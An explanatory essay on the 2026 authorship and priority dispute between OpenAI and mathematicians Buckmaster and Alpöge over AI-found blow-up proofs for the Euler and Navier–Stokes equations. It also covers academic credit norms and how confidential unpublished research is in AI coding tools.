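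Alpöge gave slightly more detail in his post of 8 September, which eChai reproduces. He wrote of "hearing the loud convo in the hallway", and singled out an offer of a Millennium Prize on condition that his name came off the paper. If he meant the hallway remark literally, he overheard part of a call, and his post is the closest thing to a witness account. But he doesn't say whose voice he heard, and he may only have meant that he had heard about the call from others. He also had an obvious interest in the dispute.

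Alpöge doesn't name the paper either, but he more likely meant one on Navier–Stokes, because he had just been discussing authorship of the final step to Navier–Stokes and the prize is for that problem.

Bubeck's post differs from Buckmaster's statement on the prize. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to call both men deserving if it posted after them, and he mentions no condition about authorship. Altman's account is ambiguous. He wrote that OpenAI had offered to let the pair go first, to suggest that they should get the prize and, optionally, to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite, but added, "We felt it was challenging to offer the same to Levent". If "the same" means lead authorship, Altman agrees with Bubeck. If it includes the prize, OpenAI was willing to recommend Buckmaster but not Alpöge, because of where Alpöge worked. The first reading is more natural, since Altman had just used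 "they" for the people who should get the prize, but the second would explain what Alpöge says he heard.

Bubeck is therefore probably right that the authorship dispute concerned a paper on Navier–Stokes. But this doesn't settle Buckmaster's complaint, because he and Bubeck had different ideas of what the paper would be. Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof and assumed that it completed the approach he and Alpöge had been following. To him, a paper without Alpöge would have excluded his collaborator from their joint project just as it reached its goal. Bubeck thought of it as a paper about OpenAI's theorem, to which Alpöge had contributed nothing. But on that view Buckmaster had contributed nothing either, and OpenAI still wanted him as an author.

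### Bubeck's reasons

Bubeck says the treatment differed because it would have been inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to author OpenAI's work. He also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He wanted to give the pair access to OpenAI's internal model so they could try to close the gap to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to handle giving unreleased technology to a competitor's employee.

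The worry about access is reasonable, since few companies would let a rival's employee use an unreleased product, and someone who worked with the model for days could learn a good deal about its abilities. It is a much weaker reason for keeping Alpöge off a rewrite. He could have rewritten the finished proof without using the model, and OpenAI released the proof to everyone two days later. Bubeck had also offered, in his first text, to share everything with him. The remaining objection is about whose name appears on OpenAI's result. OpenAI had a commercial reason to care about that, because it was presenting the proof as evidence of how capable its models had become.

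Buckmaster maintains that the collaboration was purely personal. In his email of 3 September he contrasted it with an earlier collaboration with DeepMind, which had a formal arrangement. This does not contradict Bubeck's claim about internal models, because two friends can work together without an agreement between their employers while one of them uses tools he has only through his job.

If the pair did use unreleased Claude models, the project was less separate from Anthropic than the word "personal" suggests. Buckmaster could pay for Codex out of his research funds, but he could not have bought access to those models. His statement lists "Anthropic's Claude" among the tools without saying which versions, and Alpöge wrote only of "me and claude". Bubeck is the only source for the admission. If his account is right, Alpöge had help from Anthropic's technology, but that does not show that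 Anthropic was running the project.

Bubeck also complains that Alpöge refused to attend any of the meetings despite repeated requests, which made Bubeck feel he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Both sides agree that Alpöge did not attend. But Alpöge worked for Anthropic, so his absence was also a way to keep the company out of the talks, and Buckmaster, who was on the calls, worked for a university.

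### The career remark

Bubeck says the call turned hostile and that he faced "a litany of slander". He quotes Buckmaster as telling him, "there is nothing you can do, I simply do not trust you". Buckmaster doesn't mention an outburst. He says he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt and whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, and that he did not get straight answers. Those questions could have felt like accusations to Bubeck, especially if Buckmaster asked them angrily, and a written statement would not convey his tone.

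The two men then describe the exchange that gave the dispute its best-known line.

| | Buckmaster's account | Bubeck's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buckmaster's warning | He would go public with what had happened if OpenAI released its result in the way it proposed | He would take unfounded accusations to the press if OpenAI announced its result |
| The reply | "Why would you ruin your career?" | He asked why anyone would risk their career over such accusations |
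| What came next | Buckmaster asked why going public would ruin an academic's career, and heard that if he did not want the speaker to be nice, "then I don't have to be nice" | He withdrew the remark on the spot |

Buckmaster does not say which of the two OpenAI mathematicians asked the question. Axios attributed it to Bubeck, whose apology confirms that he asked it. "I deeply apologize for this extremely poor choice of words," he wrote, adding that the words were "the opposite of what I was trying to convey". Live Science reported after the press briefing of 8 September that Bubeck flatly denied the allegations. It did not mention the apology.

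Buckmaster and Bubeck differ over what Buckmaster had threatened to do. By Buckmaster's account, he objected to a particular way of releasing the result, so OpenAI could have avoided the publicity by changing its plan. By Bubeck's account, OpenAI could have avoided it only by withholding its proof. Someone who understood the warning as Bubeck described it could have felt threatened first.

TNW writes that Buckmaster describes the career remark as a threat, but Buckmaster does not use that word. The remark alone could have been a clumsy warning that false accusations would harm the accuser. The second reply is harder to read as concern for Buckmaster. He had asked what the first remark meant, which gave Bubeck a chance to explain or apologise, and by Buckmaster's account the reply was that OpenAI's side did not have to be nice.

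That reply need not have been a threat to his career either. OpenAI had been offering credit, a recommendation for the prize and lead authorship, so "not being nice" could have meant withdrawing those offers. That would still have been pressure, but of a kind common in negotiations. Bubeck's apology covers only the career remark, and TNW's report of his posts includes no response to the "not being nice" line. If he said it, either he had not yet withdrawn the career remark or the withdrawal did not calm things for long. Buckmaster does not mention a withdrawal.

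### After the calls

Some time later Alpöge received a text proposing that he and Bubeck speak one on one. "I don't know if Tristan is being fully rational right now," the sender wrote. Buckmaster quotes the message in his statement but does not name the sender. Bubeck's side may have thought a calmer conversation with Alpöge could still save a joint announcement. But the text also invited Alpöge to negotiate without Buckmaster. A few hours earlier, OpenAI had proposed a paper to Buckmaster without Alpöge. Alpöge declined and said conversations should be with Buckmaster. Bubeck emailed Buckmaster that night to ask for another talk on Monday, but Buckmaster did not reply.

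Altman defended his staff less than half an hour after Bubeck posted his account. He said he had been in touch with the team for much of that weekend, and that all of them, including Bubeck, had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". He also said that OpenAI had been open to other solutions and that Alpöge had not been willing to talk or coordinate. Altman may have heard about the calls the day they took place, which would make him better informed than most people who commented, but nothing suggests that he was on them. His description of the offers supports the claim that OpenAI wanted to share credit. However, Bubeck had just published an apology, which is hard to reconcile with the word "throughout".

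Mark Chen told reporters that he was "a little disappointed with the allegations". Noam Brown called Bubeck "a really sweet guy with great intentions", and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic posted the same words about Alpöge. Neither Brown nor Douglas described the calls.

No recording or transcript of the calls has emerged, and there is no sign of an inquiry by NYU or any other body. TNW noted in September that no independent process had tested either account. Besides Buckmaster and Bubeck, the second OpenAI mathematician is best placed to say what happened, but that person's version is not public. OpenAI may also have a partial written record, because Buckmaster says colleagues were sending Bubeck corrections over an internal chat as the two spoke. Those messages could show whether Bubeck reported a threat to go to the press, and perhaps whether anyone discussed taking Alpöge's name off the Euler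 paper.

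## Was it fair to race on a rumour, and who deserves credit?

OpenAI's agents found their proof on 5 September, the day before anyone spoke. OpenAI and Buckmaster agree that the agents started after a rumour reached the company. Some mathematicians think OpenAI behaved badly by starting at all, even if no model learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. Whether they are right depends partly on how much the rumour revealed.

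### What the rumour gave away

The best record of the rumour comes from Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, whose posts eChai reproduces. An OpenAI employee first told him, thirdhand, that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. On Wednesday 2 September, a different friend at OpenAI told him it had solved two. Glazer didn't believe either version and said so on Reddit. Then a professor he knew heard from "a credible source" that the problem was the Hodge conjecture, not Navier–Stokes. Finally, Glazer learned that in the original version of the rumour, Claude had proved both, and Navier–Stokes had turned out to be *true*.

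He says that Tao posted an essay imagining a solution to Navier–Stokes the day after his Reddit posts, and this matches the essay's date, Thursday 3 September.

The post that made the rumour famous came too late to matter. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI for a large audience, "predicted" on X that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes, and 3.4 million people saw the post over a weekend. Glazer puts the post after Tao's essay, so the weekend must have been 5 and 6 September, when OpenAI's agents were finishing. eChai instead places it two days before Buckmaster's email of 3 September, which would be 1 September, the day OpenAI started. Curran also had no information of his own.

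Nearly every detail of the rumour was wrong. The result was a blow-up for Euler, and it came from a personal collaboration, not from Anthropic. Nothing explains the mention of Hodge, but some of the other errors are easy to explain. The pair had an unfinished proof for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, which people could easily shorten to "Navier–Stokes", and they had obtained two results on 15 August, which may be where "two" came from.

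Glazer also found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading the story could trace it to anyone outside OpenAI. Probably one garbled tip reached the company, and employees then heard it from each other and took the repetition for confirmation. The story is unlikely to have started with somebody looking at the pair's Codex sessions, because a person who had read the drafts would not have thought they were about the Hodge conjecture or proved that fluids stay smooth.

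None of the versions Glazer collected mentions an outside force or any method. Kevin Bryan, the economist who defended OpenAI over the training data, wrote that it had followed "rumors of a strategy that might work". He concedes more than OpenAI does, and he gave no source. If he was right, OpenAI had a hint about the mathematics, which makes the race look much worse.

A rumour is useful even if it doesn't reveal the method, because it suggests that the problem is within reach. To use invented numbers, suppose a company values a famous proof at $50 million and an attempt costs $5 million. If a rumour raises the company's estimate of its chance of success from 5% to 30%, the attempt goes from a bad bet to a very good one. Anil Madhavapeddy had recently pointed out that in computer security, a rumour that a program has a flaw is now enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Simon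 Willison asked whether the same had become true of mathematics.

The rumour may also have influenced OpenAI's choice of problem. OpenAI says it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes because of its own Euler proof. But when it contacted the pair on 6 September, it believed "from the rumor" that they had solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI does not say when it first heard that the rumour was about Navier–Stokes. If it heard this before it moved the agents, the rumour was another reason to move them.

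### What mathematicians owe each other

Priority normally goes to whoever first makes a complete proof public, and the date on a preprint usually settles it. Two people who independently prove a result at about the same time share the credit. Mathematicians treat an idea they hear in conversation as belonging to the person who had it, so they ask before building on it and credit that person in print. But anyone who hears that a colleague has solved a problem is free to keep working on it. These are customs, and a mathematician who breaks them mostly risks a bad reputation.

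The customs have failed before, between people who had far more in common than Buckmaster and OpenAI. In 1948 Atle Selberg had an unpublished formula about prime numbers, which Paul Erdős learned from another mathematician's lecture in Princeton. Within days Erdős used it to prove something new about the spacing of primes, and Selberg used that result to complete an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Erdős wanted a joint paper, but Selberg wanted each of them to publish his own work. They published separately, on bad terms.

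If OpenAI's account is right, Erdős started with more than OpenAI did, because he had the formula itself. He also told Selberg what he was doing while he worked. OpenAI told Buckmaster and Alpöge only once it had finished, although Buckmaster had written to one of its mathematicians on 3 September, two days after its agents started running. A university mathematician working on the same problem would normally have answered such an email by saying so. The reply Buckmaster quotes does not mention OpenAI's effort. Its author may not have known about it, but someone at OpenAI did, and nobody told Buckmaster for three more days.

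Mathematicians had already asked companies to accept academic norms, though OpenAI could answer that these don't bind it because it is not a university. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, includes a request that commercial users of AI meet the standards expected of academic research. Bubeck said he had come into the discussions "following academic norms", so he at least seems to accept that they apply.

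Speed strains these customs more than commerce does. The customs developed among people who needed months or years to catch up with each other. A mathematician with a year's lead could spend several weeks writing the proof up properly, and a rival who heard about it could do little in that time. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours. A mathematician who takes time to write carefully can lose to a competitor that fast, even if the competitor breaks no rule.

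The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer objected on 19 September that OpenAI had raced two mathematicians "on the smell of a rumour (not even an announcement)". The lack of an announcement matters. In a timeline that eChai quotes, Tao recorded that on 31 August a mathematician named Stadlmann lowered a well-known bound on the gaps between primes from 246 to 240, and that within four days AI companies were racing to announce improvements. That may be tiresome for Stadlmann, but her paper was already public, with her name and method on it, while the two mathematicians OpenAI raced had made nothing public.

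### Who gets credit for which result

Most of the credit is easier to assign than the argument suggests.

The forced Euler result belongs to the pair. They published first, and OpenAI recognises their priority.

OpenAI deserves credit for the unforced Euler result, since nobody else had a complete proof on 8 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge say they already had another, unreleased proof of the forced case that used the same waves. If dated drafts confirm this, the pair deserve credit for finding the mechanism independently, but not for the unforced theorem.

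Credit for forced Navier–Stokes, the prize problem, also belongs to OpenAI. Tao thought the pair's method would very probably extend to it, and he may well have been right, but mathematicians don't credit people with a theorem for coming close to proving it. That may seem harsh on the pair, but the same rule applies to everyone.

The programme behind the pair's work came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their position with respect to the forced Euler result is something like Richard Hamilton's with respect to the Poincaré conjecture, the only other Millennium problem that anyone had solved. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture by completing a programme that Hamilton had begun two decades earlier. The theorem is Perelman's, but he turned down the Clay prize in 2010, partly because he thought Hamilton had contributed no less than he had. Quanta Magazine traces Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's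 approach to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told the magazine, adding that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI owes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the solution as following "a strategy closely related to" that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and points to references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper. But the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the society was probably looking at the Euler paper, which draws much more on their work. Still, they had spent years showing that forced blow-up was a serious approach, and a historical survey in a paper on the subject should have mentioned them.

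### The medallists' declaration and other criticism

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao, one of the signatories, posted on his blog. It does not name OpenAI, Buckmaster or Alpöge, or discuss rumours or private drafts, though people often cite it as the profession's verdict on OpenAI.

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to show that somebody had understood something new, and that other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the proof until a student could follow it. An AI company that treats solutions as a benchmark may get them without that understanding, and the medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" answers "could destroy fertile ground". Stanislav Smirnov, another signatory, discussed this in *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an interview in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. Friends had told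 him that mathematicians complaining about AI were like labourers complaining about excavators. He replied that the dig was an archaeological one, where an excavator is faster but may smash the things people are digging for.

In one passage that does bear on the dispute, the medallists write that companies often rush to announce solutions, without time to write them up properly or to cite "relevant previous work of others", and that this raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. The omission of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa fits that description, as does the Euler paper that Buckmaster called "AI slop", although he blames OpenAI for the hurry. The declaration is aimed at AI companies in general, including Alpöge's employer.

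The timing still connects it to the affair. Tao writes that it grew out of discussions over the previous week, and Smirnov said that most of his colleagues had not expected such quick progress or such a controversy. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now had mixed feelings about the OpenAI promotional video he had appeared in a few months earlier, which he called "that infamous advertisement".

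Tao had warned about this kind of race before he knew one was under way. In an essay of 3 September, he used Navier–Stokes as an example and imagined a company running the whole search internally, with enormous computing power, and producing a solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He compared open problems from before the AI era to steel made before the first atomic tests, which nobody can make any more, and suggested that mathematicians might have to put some classes of problem off limits to automated solvers. In another post, he retold the 2013 discovery that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, as if today's AI companies had existed then. In his retelling, Yitang Zhang, who made the breakthrough, remains an adjunct lecturer, and James Maynard, who later won a Fields Medal, leaves the field.

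This is a good argument about how races affect a subject, and it does not depend on anyone having behaved badly. It also seems to have been too pessimistic about this problem so far. Within three months Lei and Ren had simplified OpenAI's proof, and the pair had settled the unforced question by a different route. The pair also used AI heavily for that, so it may not much comfort people who worry about what students will learn from such problems.

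The European Mathematical Society's statement of 10 September is the only one of these texts written about this case, and the friendliest to OpenAI. The society raises authorship and credit as questions to resolve, but it worries most that OpenAI used a model that other mathematicians can't get. That unequal access makes the race hard to call fair. The society still joins "in admiration and celebration of this achievement", and does not complain about the rumour.

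### In defence of the race

The simplest defence of racing on a rumour is that open problems belong to no one. The Clay Mathematics Institute's list is public, and nobody had to register an interest before starting work. If rumours of progress barred others from working on a problem, a mathematician could reserve it for years by dropping hints.

This does justify starting. OpenAI also thought it was racing Anthropic, a company with powerful models of its own, and neither side in a race between two AI companies needs much sympathy. But once Buckmaster's email arrived on 3 September, at least one person at OpenAI had reason to think the company was competing with a professor and his friend, and with a customer. Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to show off its new model and did not think hard enough about how it would look to scoop people who had been using its products on the problem. That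 seems about right, and it describes carelessness more than malice.

It is harder to say what anyone gained from the hurry. Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets and funds a prize for AI in mathematics, argued that the same result was only a few months away on consumer hardware. If he is right, OpenAI brought the theorem forward by only that much. OpenAI says it does this work because people should know how fast AI is progressing. That is a serious reason, but the proof would have shown this just as well two weeks later, after the pair had finished their papers.

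Some mathematicians reject the medallists' premises. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. His main objection is to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians want understanding for the sake of solving problems, others the reverse, and he does not want to tell the first group, which includes him, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group and gets early, free access to its models, but says the company has never paid him. People have enlisted him on OpenAI's side, which is unfair because he says he is not joining an opposing camp, and his objection concerns the purpose of mathematics, not how OpenAI treated the pair.

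Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes much further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He writes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. He also argues that it is a discovery in itself when a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine. He compares such problems to finding longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards. Satellite navigation has made it trivial, and nobody mourns the change.

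Nguyen accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever is first. If he is right about where this leads, priority will matter less and disputes like this one may fade. But that is little help to people whose careers still depend on the present system. OpenAI also hurried, which suggests that it still thought being first was important.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replied to the medallists on the same site. He agrees with them about understanding but finds their complaint about companies naive, since corporations were never going to share mathematicians' aims. He also asks who built the incentives. Departments count papers, journals compete for results, and young mathematicians hear "publish or perish" before their careers have begun. He writes that it is strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.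 The same argument could apply to priority, since mathematicians decided long ago that being first by a day counts, and OpenAI followed that rule with far more computing power than anyone had planned for.

### Two other complaints about credit

OpenAI had made similar omissions before the one in its Navier–Stokes paper. According to eChai, three mathematicians told Scientific American in August 2026 that they objected to how OpenAI had presented ten results from its Astra model. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said a result on sphere packing had relied on his 2016 paper. "They are running roughshod over the work of others who came before them," he said. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge, discussing a result in group theory, complained of a "big PR machine". OpenAI said it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice".

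OpenAI was criticised over credit again after the September row. On 26 October it released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. This criticism carries more weight than the August complaints, because the committee was there to judge the proof, while Miller was defending his own paper.

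eChai calls the August complaint and Buckmaster's "the same complaint". They overlap only on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Miller and the committee were concerned with earlier work that OpenAI had failed to credit, whereas Buckmaster's questions about Codex concern drafts that nobody outside was supposed to see. A company that is careless with citations has not thereby shown that it takes private work, and the pattern should not make anyone more confident that it did.

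There is a mundane explanation for the pattern. A model learns from an enormous number of papers and can use an idea without any record of which paper it came from. A human expert would often recognise the source and add the citation. But Bubeck says his team had no expert in fluid dynamics, and OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, so there was little chance for anyone to notice who was missing from the references.

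## How confidential is research kept in AI coding tools?

Axios wrote on 8 September that the controversy raised the basic question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the pair's drafts were safe in Codex. A customer who suspects that a model has learned from his work can ask the provider and then decide whether to believe the reply. Wu argues in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* that this would be true even if the provider were honest, because the work is on somebody else's computer. A large company can negotiate for administrative logs and outside audit reports, but it still can't search the provider's systems itself.

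The provider may not be able to settle the question either. On 8 September OpenAI had good reason to clear itself, but it said only that a contribution from the pair's data through training was unlikely.

Simon Willison has been asking for some time what companies mean when they say they use customers' data to improve their models. He once asked someone at OpenAI whether another user could get one of his API keys (secret codes that give access to a paid service) out of a model if Codex had read it. The person said OpenAI took great care to prevent this but wouldn't describe how.

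A user can test whether a provider trains on their conversations by inventing a mathematical term, defining it in a conversation that is eligible for training, and asking models released later what it means. The user needs to ask from a different account, because chatbots can remember earlier conversations with the same person. If a model produces the invented definition, the provider almost certainly trained on the conversation. Failure to produce it is very weak evidence that the provider did not, since a model can train on a text once and be unable to repeat it.

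Europeans also have a right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and what it uses the data for. That should cover conversations still linked to an account, but it does not cover text that the company has fully anonymised, which is probably what a mathematician would most want to know about.

### Five ways for a draft to get out

Most of the argument since September has been about training, but a draft in a coding tool is also exposed in other ways. A setting that addresses one of them usually doesn't affect the others.

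The provider stores the research that users send it. In the developer documentation that Wu quotes, OpenAI says it keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer where the law requires. Hackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. It later ordered the company to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations, which neither OpenAI nor the users had wanted.

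Employees may also read some of what the provider stores, such as conversations that software flags as possible abuse. A reviewer looking for malware would be unlikely to recognise a new way of keeping a force smooth, but a company with its own mathematics team also employs people who would recognise it.

Training is the exposure that an opt-out addresses, with the gaps in OpenAI's version that matter for Codex.

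A provider can also work out what a customer is doing without anyone reading a draft or training a model on it. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, published in July, counts roughly 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. It sorts their requests by stage of research and estimates how long each task would take a person. Among the heaviest users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for everyone else. To produce these figures, OpenAI almost certainly used software that classifies researchers' conversations by content.

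The published figures don't identify anyone. But a company that can compile them could probably also search for accounts with a sudden burst of long tasks on fluid equations, and the results would be at least as useful as a rumour. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the errors in the rumour suggest that it did not.

Research can also leak when people talk about it. The rumour is the only leak that both sides acknowledge, and whoever started it may have done nothing worse than pass on good news about a colleague. The same rumour could have reached OpenAI and started the same race even if Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept every draft on a computer with no internet connection.

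### Andreas Thom's two questions

A month before Buckmaster asked about Codex, another mathematician had asked OpenAI almost the same question about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August, presented ten Astra results, including the first known non-sofic group.

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, like the rotations of a cube. Its multiplication table records how the operations combine. A group is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of this table to any desired accuracy. For about 27 years, nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

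The proof built on methods that Andreas Thom of TU Dresden had developed with Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest. The methods use expanders, networks that have few connections but are hard to cut into separate pieces. OpenAI acknowledged a large debt to their earlier work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Verge's reporting.

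Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent the preceding months discussing the same mathematics with ChatGPT, including extensions of Thom's work with Kun. Shortly after the announcement, he emailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI to ask whether the conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process", that is, whether the model had learned from them or could look them up while it worked. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes the email from Thom's posts on Mastodon.

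Sellke replied: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

Thom made the exchange public in September, after reading what OpenAI had said about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company had denied looking at their data but would not rule out that de-identified data had helped its models. "OpenAI is drawing a distinction that its answer to me erased," Thom wrote. He now thought Sellke had answered only the question about access, and called the reply misleading and "plainly dishonest".

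He had also switched off training on his conversations on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. That did not cover his colleague's account. The opt-out is also not retroactive, so his earlier conversations stayed eligible for training unless something else exempted them. Thom himself notes this, and adds that the setting is "only a promise whose implementation users cannot audit". Sellke's reply did not mention the setting.

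Thom also called Sellke's answer "unjustifiably broad", which is the fairer criticism. Someone who asks whether A or B happened and is told "that did not happen" will reasonably conclude that neither did. If Sellke had checked only one, he should have said so. But he was dishonest only if he knew his answer was wrong or didn't care whether it was, and the email doesn't show that.

The two answers also concerned different models. Thom had asked about a version of Astra that had finished its work by 1 August, while the pair asked about a model that OpenAI says it began training on 28 August. OpenAI could have had good grounds for an unqualified denial about the first model but not the second, for example if the data for that version of Astra ended before Thom's conversations began. Sellke gave no such reason. OpenAI also didn't explain its later, equally unqualified assurance about Buckmaster's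 prompts.

Thom's reason for suspecting the model is weaker than his complaint about the reply. He was surprised that it had used his and Kun's approach, because specialists thought one through quantum games more promising. But his and Kun's approach was already in print. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and Thom had co-written the second. OpenAI says the tokens needed to solve all ten problems would have cost about $2,000 at the price of an earlier model. At that price, it is affordable to have a model try approaches that specialists have put aside.

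Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom did not claim to have proof and asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. He wanted to know which datasets and model versions OpenAI had used, which settings had applied to his account, and what "de-identified data" meant in practice. OpenAI had not answered his posts publicly by 10 September. Its researchers could have avoided some of these questions in August by adding a sentence on what they had checked.

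### What other providers promise

Individual users who switch to another company's coding tool may still have their work used for training or read by reviewers. Anthropic used to leave individual users' conversations out of training by default. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask these users, including those of its coding tool Claude Code, for permission to train on their conversations, using a form with the permission already switched on. It said it would keep the conversations of people who agreed for up to five years, and those of people who declined for 30 days. In April 2026 GitHub began training on the sessions of individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. In 2025 Google told individual users of its Gemini coding assistant not to submit confidential information, because human reviewers might read it.

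All three companies treated business customers differently, promising not to train on their content by default. The policies therefore vary more by type of account than by company.

Cursor is a code editor that sends users' requests through its own servers to other companies' models. Its privacy mode is meant to keep users' code out of training, but users depend on the systems of both Cursor and the model's provider, and on the contract between them. TNW mentions a row over Cursor's data terms as an example of how much protection varies by product and plan.

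Terms like these change every few months, so a group starting a long project should save a dated copy of the version it agreed to and a screenshot of its settings.

### Three people and one proof

Suppose three mathematicians have a nearly complete 100-page proof and expect to spend six months checking it and formalising it in Lean with an AI tool. They have four realistic options. The costs given are rough estimates.

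| Option | What it protects against | Cost for six months | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual plans with training switched off | Training on new conversations | $3,600 for three plans at $200 a month | Older conversations, rated answers, any separate Codex setting, storage, staff review |
| Business plan | Training, by default and under a contract | About $500 at 2025 prices, plus charges for heavy use | Storage, staff review, inference from usage, the workspace's administrator |
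| API with zero data retention | Training and most storage | $5,000 for 100 million output tokens, plus the cost of input | Exceptions to zero retention, outside tools, inference from usage |
| Open-weight model on their own machines | Everything the provider could do | From almost nothing to several hundred thousand dollars | Their own security |

The individual plans are the worst value. They cost more than a business plan, and their confidentiality depends on three people each choosing several settings correctly and never pressing the thumbs-up button.

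University groups have a free alternative to the business plan. In July OpenAI began offering accounts to academics, with a target of 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes them as roughly equivalent to the $200 plan. They include Codex, and OpenAI does not train on their content by default. A participant can invite four collaborators, but only from the same institution. The scheme would not have covered Buckmaster and Alpöge as a pair, since Alpöge works for a company. If our three mathematicians are at different universities, each may have to apply separately.

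The group needs OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, which may be hard for three people with a small budget to get. According to the documentation Wu quotes, some API functions may still store an application's state even with zero retention, and any outside tool the group connects has its own retention rules. The text also still passes through the provider's computers while the model works on it. The $5,000 in the table assumes $50 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-6 Astra implied by Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes work. Input could be expensive too if a coding tool rereads a 100-page draft at every step.

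An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so the group could run it on its own computers and keep the draft there. But a good enough model is hard to run locally. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory just to hold them, which means a server costing as much as a house. One with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes and can run on a good desktop computer, but it will be much worse at finding a gap on page 70 of a proof. The group could use a university cluster, but its administrators could then read the files. Wu, who favours local models, also warns that many tools sold as local send text out for web searches, and that a laptop may be less secure than a well-run data centre.

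As a compromise, Wu suggests that groups do confidential work locally and send a stronger model only an abstract question when they need help. This works well for a company that can remove customers' names from a spreadsheet, but less well in mathematics, where the abstract question often contains the idea that needs protecting. For example, asking a model how to tune one number so that a wave's spin and tilt vanish at the same moment would have revealed the main trick of the pair's Boussinesq proof.

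I doubt most groups need their own server. A business or academic account is a sensible choice for ordinary unpublished work, because the remaining risks are small and few people would want to steal it. If the provider itself would spend millions of dollars to find a proof first, the group has reason to get zero retention, or to keep the decisive idea offline until it is written up. In either case, the group should decide who may know about the result, since none of the four options would have stopped the rumour.

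### Proving a date without publishing

A group that can't fully protect an idea can still protect its claim to it with a cryptographic hash, the digital fingerprint that the pair meant to print in their porous-medium paper. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can recover the text from the hash.

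The group calculates the hash of its draft and has a third party date the hash. OpenTimestamps, a free service, does this by combining many people's hashes and recording the result in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to alter. The service never receives the draft. If the group publishes the file months later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file existed by that date. The dates in a group's own version-control system are not enough, because users can set them to anything.

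The group must keep the exact file, since even a changed line ending would alter the hash. If it hashes a single sentence, such as "the Euler equations blow up", a rival can guess the sentence and check it against the hash, so the group should add a long random string before hashing and keep a copy of the string. A well-known mathematician who posts a 64-character hash on social media may also start the rumours he wanted to avoid.

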